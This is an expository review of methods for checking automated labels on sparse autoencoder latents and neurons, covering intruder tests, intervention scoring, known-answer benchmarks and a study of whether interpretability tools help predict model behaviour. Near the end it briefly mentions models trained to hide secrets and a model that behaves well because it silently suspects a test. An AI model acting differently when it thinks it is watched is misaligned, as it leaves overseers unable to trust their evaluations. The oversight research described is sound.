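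"Einstein" and "scientist" can both be good labels for latents from two autoencoders trained on the same network, and neither autoencoder gives the one correct decomposition. Leask and colleagues say that the choice of autoencoder size is subjective and should depend on the task. Their experiments covered two small models, and they don't rule out that another method could find canonical units.

### True labels for features that aren't unique

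A fair criticism of the null-test results is that they refute a claim few practitioners need. A surveyor can divide a country into counties or river basins, and an accurate description of a basin doesn't become false because counties exist. Similarly, the label for Supreme Court citations correctly predicts when one latent is active, whether or not another training run would have produced that latent. Paulo and Belrose draw a similar conclusion and advise treating an autoencoder's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of the features that the model uses.

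Méloux and colleagues defend a more demanding version. They treat an explanation as a model of the network and judge it by how well it predicts the network's behavior, including after researchers intervene, and by how certain researchers can be of it. Many explanations may meet this standard, and a researcher can use any of them. When Anthropic's researchers replaced a Texas feature with a California one, Claude answered "Sacramento". That result would have been just as informative even if another training run had split Texas into two latents.

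On this view, comparison with a random network is a minimum standard. Méloux and colleagues call the test "a very low bar", but when they applied it to classifiers trained on activations, it removed some false discoveries and substantially reduced the size of other effects. A feature could pass the test and still have no effect on the network's output.

This defence weakens claims about what a network lacks. Paulo and Belrose quote some researchers' hope that listing all of a model's features would make it possible to verify that "a model will never lie". If a third of the latents in one autoencoder have no match in eight others, a list from a single run isn't enough to verify this. Someone who searches the labels for deception and finds none has learned only that this autoencoder has no latent with such a label, and another seed might have produced one.

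## Checks that do not rest on one model reading another's label

A null test shows how easily a meaningless decomposition can receive good labels, but not whether a particular label is right. Checking a particular label requires a standard that comes from neither the explainer nor the scorer, such as the subject model's behaviour on new text, a description fixed in advance, or a person's judgement. These checks usually still use language models to write the test text or judge the result, and how useful a check is depends on the role the models play.

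### Sentences written to fit the label

In 2023, Huang and colleagues checked GPT-4's best-scoring neuron labels against GPT-2 XL's own activations. The neurons were inactive on 36% of the text that fit their labels, and the labels missed half of the text that activated the neurons. One neuron with a label about reflexive pronouns was active on "They blamed themselves for the failure" and on a sentence about twisting a doorknob, but inactive on "She prepared herself for the interview".

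Part of the gap between these error rates and the high scores comes from how the audit defined activity. It counted any value above zero, whereas a simulation score depends mostly on strong activations. A label that fits only a neuron's strongest activity could therefore score 0.8 and still miss half of the activating text. The definition doesn't explain why some sentences fit the label but left the neuron inactive, because counting weak activity makes that error less likely.

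The researchers also tested whether several neurons with similar labels represent a concept together. For each label, they took the neurons with the most similar labels and trained a linear classifier to predict from their activations whether a text fits the label. The table compares the F1 scores with those for neurons chosen at random.

| Neurons combined | Chosen by label | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
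| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

With 16 neurons, the labels hardly matter, because the classifier learns the concept from its training examples and can find some trace of it in almost any group of that size.

The same audit also ran a causal test that needs no language model as judge. It replaced neurons' values with their values from another prompt, on tasks that GPT-2 XL already solved, such as completing "The capital of Canada is". The test covered about 80,000 labels, 27% of the total, for concepts such as numbers, verbs and locations. Except on numbers, the labels were no better than chance at picking out neurons that had a causal effect. Choosing neurons by how well their recorded activity tracked the relevant words worked better. In the first layer, the top 20% by this measure accounted for 80% of the causal effect.

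GPT-3.5 wrote and sorted the test text, so the error rates depend partly on it, but the causal result does not. The researchers used ordinary code for labels about spelling, which GPT-3.5 handled badly because it reads tokens and not letters. They also dropped sentences that were ambiguous under the label, which probably made vague labels look more accurate by removing their doubtful cases. The numbers are out of date, but the method can be applied to any feature.

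### Labels based on a feature's effect on the output

Intervention scoring, which Paulo and colleagues proposed, takes the subject model's own output as its standard. If $z$ is the label, $g$ the text that the subject model writes normally and $i$ the text that it writes with the feature changed, the score is

$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid i) - \log p(z \mid g)\big],$$

where $p$ is the probability that the scorer gives the label after reading the text, and the average runs over prompts. Suppose the label "words about reputation" has a log-probability of −20 after the normal text and −14 after the changed text. The difference is 6, so the change made the label about 400 times as probable.

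Intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores on latents from layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B. Some latents whose labels describe their inputs poorly, such as the one that makes the model produce words about reputation, are easier to describe by their effect on the model's output. Labels assigned to the wrong latents scored lower than correctly assigned labels.

The changed text is a measurement, but the scorer's opinion of how well the label fits it cannot be checked against any recorded answer, so the method is closer to direct rating than to detection. The randomly assigned labels are a partial safeguard, because a scorer that rated every label equally well would not have separated them from the real ones.

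Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, wrote the labels themselves from the output. They used two methods:

- Vocabulary projection uses the matrix that turns the subject model's final activations into a number for each token in its vocabulary. Multiplying a feature's direction by that matrix gives a list of the tokens it promotes and suppresses.
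- Token change amplifies the feature while the model reads 32 random passages, and lists the tokens whose numbers change most.

GPT-4o mini then wrote a label from the list. Both methods take little compute because neither requires searching millions of tokens for text that activates the feature.

The researchers tested about 12,000 features from four models in two ways. For the input, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to the label and five that shouldn't, and the label passed if the first group produced more activation on average. For the output, the subject model continued three open prompts, such as "I think", with the feature amplified at four strengths, which gave 12 texts. It did the same for each of two randomly chosen features. GPT-4o mini received all three sets and had to pick the one that matched the label, so guessing would succeed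 a third of the time.

Labels based on activating text generally did better on the input test, and labels based on the output did better on the output test, often by 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining the two kinds of label gave the best results on both tests, and for Gemma 2 the combinations beat the best single method by 6 to 10 points. One feature, for example, was active on text about business competition and promoted the concept of war. A reader given only one of its two labels would not think of "trade war" or "bidding war".

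To see how often the two labels differ, Gur-Arieh and colleagues read both for 100 latents whose labels had passed the tests. In 41 cases, the labels were similar. In 23, the output label was a more general version of the input label, and in another 23, the two described different aspects that made sense together. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation.

GPT-4o mini both wrote the labels and judged the output test, but self-preference can't have helped much. The judge had to match one label to one of three sets of text from the subject model, so a preference for the label would not have pointed it to the right set. A more serious weakness is that the output test resembles the method behind the output labels. Token change measures what happens when a feature is amplified, and the test amplifies it again on other prompts. This favours output labels, just as testing on strongly activating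 passages favours labels written from such passages. Because the test uses amplified values, it also doesn't measure what the feature contributes when the model runs normally.

Output labels can also help find text that activates a latent when none is known. The researchers took 1,850 Gemma 2 latents that Neuronpedia listed as never active and built 1,600 prompts for each from the output labels and token lists. At least one prompt worked for 62% of the residual-stream latents and 9% of the feed-forward latents. In 73% of the successes, the prompt was a single token after the usual start marker. The main results don't include random-token prompts for comparison, so it isn't clear how much the labels contributed. Still, the experiment shows that the right text can activate many latents listed as dead.

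### Finding the passage that doesn't belong

The intruder test of Paulo and Belrose uses no label. The evaluator sees five passages and looks for the one that doesn't activate a given latent. The four genuine passages are 32 tokens long and come from the same tenth of the latent's activation range, while the intruder activates some other latent. The software marks the active tokens in the genuine passages and about as many random tokens in the intruder. Recorded activations determine the right answer, and the evaluator's success rate measures how easy the pattern is to see.

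Paulo and Belrose themselves had a 65% success rate on 56 latents, compared with 20% for guessing. Their rate rose to 78% on the strongest activations. The latents came from four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven.

They then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same task, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores. Claude usually found latents harder than the person did. This is reassuring, because a model that relied on patterns people can't see should have found some latents easier.

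The test was also run on other models. The table uses ordinary correlations, so Claude's figure differs slightly from 0.85. The last column is an average calculated from the published correlations between pairs of models.

| Model | Correlation with the human | Average correlation with the other large models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.78 | 0.88 |
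| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.62 |

The four large models agree with one another slightly more than any of them agrees with the human. A shared bias would produce this pattern, but so would noise in the human's scores, because the human saw only 10 to 20 questions per latent and the models saw 100. An accuracy of 65% has a standard error of about 12 points with 15 questions and about 5 points with 100. If the latents' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 25 points, the extra noise alone would lower a correlation of 0.88 to about 0.80, which is the average correlation between the human and the large models. The data therefore can't distinguish a shared bias from the effect of having too few human answers.

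The human comparison has other limits. Two people rated a smaller set of 40 latents with three to five questions each. Their scores correlated at 0.87 with each other, while Claude's correlated at 0.86 with one rater's and 0.69 with the other's. The raters had designed the test and knew what sparse autoencoder latents tend to look like, so people without that experience might do worse.

Even strong agreement wouldn't show what the evaluators were noticing. Jedryszek and Crook (2026) tested this in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*. Boltz-1 is a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, which are chains of amino acids. The passages were short stretches of chain with the active amino acids marked. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 5,640 questions about 141 latents and was right 34.3% of the time. A simple rule that compared only which amino acids were marked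 was right 36.3% of the time. Claude answered at least half the questions correctly for 17 latents, and the rule did so for 16 of those.

So the test mostly detected latents that respond to one particular amino acid. The pattern is real, but finding it takes no understanding of biology. The prompt told Claude to start from the identity of the amino acids, which may have caused some of the overlap. Jedryszek and Crook recommend choosing intruders with the same marked amino acids as the genuine passages. An equivalent rule for text would pick the passage whose marked words differ from the rest. Comparing its score with a human's 65% would show how much of the human score required more than matching words.

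The judge's settings can affect the score as much as the latents do. On 20 latents with an obvious answer, Claude was right 17% of the time with a 16-token output limit and 97% of the time with a 512-token limit. A researcher who used only the shorter limit would have concluded that even the easiest latents were uninterpretable.

### Answers fixed in advance

None of these checks has a correct description to compare with the label. In 2023, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues published *FIND*, a benchmark of artificial functions on numbers and text that resemble parts of a neural network. They knew what each function did because they had built it. A language-model agent could run any input through a function, look at the output, form a hypothesis and test it. The agents often worked out a function's overall behaviour but missed local details, as the label "US cities" does for a feature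 that ignores Chicago.

When an agent describes a function in code, researchers can run that code and the original function and compare the results. When the description is in words, *FIND* uses another language model to judge whether it matches. The functions are also cleaner than real features, so success on them doesn't guarantee success on a network. Zhang and Wang checked their scoring method on 80 artificial features with known labels, which have the same limitation.

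For real networks, the closest substitute for known answers is a record that experts compiled for another purpose. Jedryszek and Crook used SwissProt, a database with curated notes on what each part of a protein does. If a language model labels a latent as active on amino acids that hold a zinc atom, the latent should be active unusually often at recorded zinc-binding sites. Jedryszek and Crook worked out each label's prediction by hand before calculating anything.

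They also split each label into a claim about the amino acid and a claim about its context. All 17 amino acid claims held up, but only 11 of the 16 testable context claims did. To test the context claims, they compared each site only with other occurrences of the same amino acid. Otherwise, a latent active on histidine could seem to detect zinc just because zinc sites contain a lot of histidine. The same split would help with the label "dates in legal documents", where a researcher would test "legal" only among passages that contain dates.

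One latent responded to a histidine in a three-part sequence called the HRD motif. Its activity was 114 times more concentrated there than on histidines in general, but it detected only nine of the 23 motifs in the data. The label correctly describes where the latent is active but would mislead anyone who used the latent to find every motif. Another latent, for zinc sites, failed the intruder test with a score of 42%, yet its label matched the database, so a low intruder score doesn't show that a label is wrong.

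The standard wasn't entirely separate from the model that wrote the labels, because that model had seen nearby SwissProt notes. Leaving out the proteins it had read changed no verdicts. Broader exclusions left two latents untestable and put a third below the threshold.

No such database exists for language models, so researchers have used published findings instead. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* describes an agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, that studies six published circuits. A circuit is a set of components that together perform a task. Most of these components are attention heads, which move information between tokens. In one task, the model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The agent chose its own experiments, making about 14 tool calls per component, and wrote a description of each component's role. GPT-5 then matched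 each description to one of the experts' descriptions.

The agent's findings looked competitive with the experts', as did those of a simpler system in which Claude read a fixed set of experimental results once. But when the researchers asked Claude about the Mary-and-John circuit without giving it any results, it listed the heads and their roles from memory. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of recalling the circuit. The agent, the judge and the expert descriptions could therefore agree because they all draw on the same published paper.

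Claude showed few of the usual signs of recall. It never mentioned recognising the task, seldom used the paper's terms and didn't reproduce the paper's findings perfectly. On other circuits, it could guess plausible roles without having memorised them, since only a few kinds of component appear in the literature.

To test whether Claude was using its experimental results or only its memory, the researchers mixed the results with a scrambled version of them. Accuracy hardly changed until the mixture was more than 70% noise, then fell sharply. Memory alone would have kept accuracy high, so Claude was using the results. At lower noise levels, Claude may have filled the gaps from memory or may still have been able to detect the pattern.

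The published answers were also open to question. Experts had described one head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but on 150 passages of ordinary text, it attended most to that token only 42% of the time.

The researchers therefore tried a check that uses neither experts nor a judge. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. They exchanged the weights that determine where a head looks, and separately the weights that determine what it copies, on 40 examples of each task. The distance between two heads is the average change in the model's next-token probabilities. For each head, let $a$ be the average distance to the others in its group and $b$ the average distance to the nearest other group. The silhouette score is

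$$\frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}.$$

A head with $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.4$ scores 0.5, and a head closer to another group than to its own has a negative score. The table gives the average score for groups formed in four ways.

| Task | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent's groups | Single reading by Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
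| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Tracking objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both automated systems formed better groups than chance, but on most tasks they scored well below the experts. Even the experts' scores were low, perhaps partly because heads in different layers receive differently encoded input, so replacing one head with another could fail even if both do the same job. On four of the five tasks, groups with higher scores tended to match the experts' groups more closely, but on Pythia-160M there was no relation.

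Exchanging weights between heads tests whether the heads are grouped correctly, but not whether their descriptions are accurate. An agent that grouped the heads correctly but described them all wrongly would get a perfect result.

### Whether labels help anyone predict the model

An accurate label can still be useless. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) measured a tool's usefulness by whether it helps predict how a model will respond to an edited prompt. In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained a piece of code, and in 26 of 30 responses it gave the wrong range for a function with parameters called "max" and "min". After the researchers' software renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made the mistake in one of 30.

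The researchers collected 1,294 claims of this kind about Gemma, each stating that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs. A claim counted as true if the rate had moved by at least 50 percentage points and false if it had moved by at most 15. A language model read the original conversation and the claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some versions, it could also use one of three tools that read Gemma's activations:

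- labelled sparse autoencoder latents, with the 15 most active at each chosen token and their Neuronpedia labels
- an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations
- a natural language autoencoder, which describes an activation in several short passages

The table gives the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance.

| Information available | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
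|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With labelled latents | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |
| With an activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With a natural language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |

No tool helped any of the three, and two of the tools made Gemini much worse. The result was the same on Qwen3 8B, with more or fewer tool calls, and after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve the prompts.

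The predictors did use the tools. With the natural language autoencoder, Opus changed its yes-or-no answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, and more than 80% of those changes were towards "no effect". Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. In one conversation, Gemma used the channel name "xqc" in a tool call because it was the default value in another tool. The explanations of Gemma's activations were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default wouldn't matter. It had answered correctly from the conversation alone.

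The outputs almost always covered both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but rarely the connection between them. For 99.4% of the true claims, none of the explanations that the predictor requested stated that this part of the prompt caused the behaviour. So the labels could be accurate and still leave out the causal link that the predictor needed.

The outside standard here is Gemma's own behaviour, sampled 30 times per prompt. Language models did nearly all the other work. Claude Opus 4.6 found the odd behaviours and designed the prompt edits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 counted how often each behaviour occurred, and Opus 4.8 picked the claims. Further judging steps removed edits that changed several things at once or had no clear mechanism. Karvonen and colleagues got the same result without these filters, and the GPT-5.5 and Gemini results make it unlikely that the finding depends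 on Claude predicting outcomes that Claude had selected. But the selection could still favour the conversation-only predictor, because the method finds only behaviours that a prompt edit can explain.

These tools have done better in earlier tests, where researchers trained a model to hide a secret or a strange habit. Such training tends to leave concepts in the activations that are not in the prompt, and a predictor can look for them, whereas the cause of ordinary behaviour is usually already in the prompt.

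Karvonen and colleagues also questioned whether these tools are useful for generating hypotheses. They took four published case studies in which natural language autoencoders had pointed to the cause of a behaviour, including the one about English prompts that got Russian replies. They gave two older Claude models, whose training ended before that work appeared, only a description of each behaviour and had them list five possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts.

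In *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, the forum post that accompanied the study, one of the researchers argues that the tools should be most useful where behaviour can't show why a model acted as it did. For example, a model might avoid causing harm because it suspects a test, but not voice the suspicion. Making a test realistic enough to find out is often impractical. In those cases, no prompt edit or measured outcome can show that the tool's description is wrong, and the post recommends treating causal claims based on it as suggestive evidence only.
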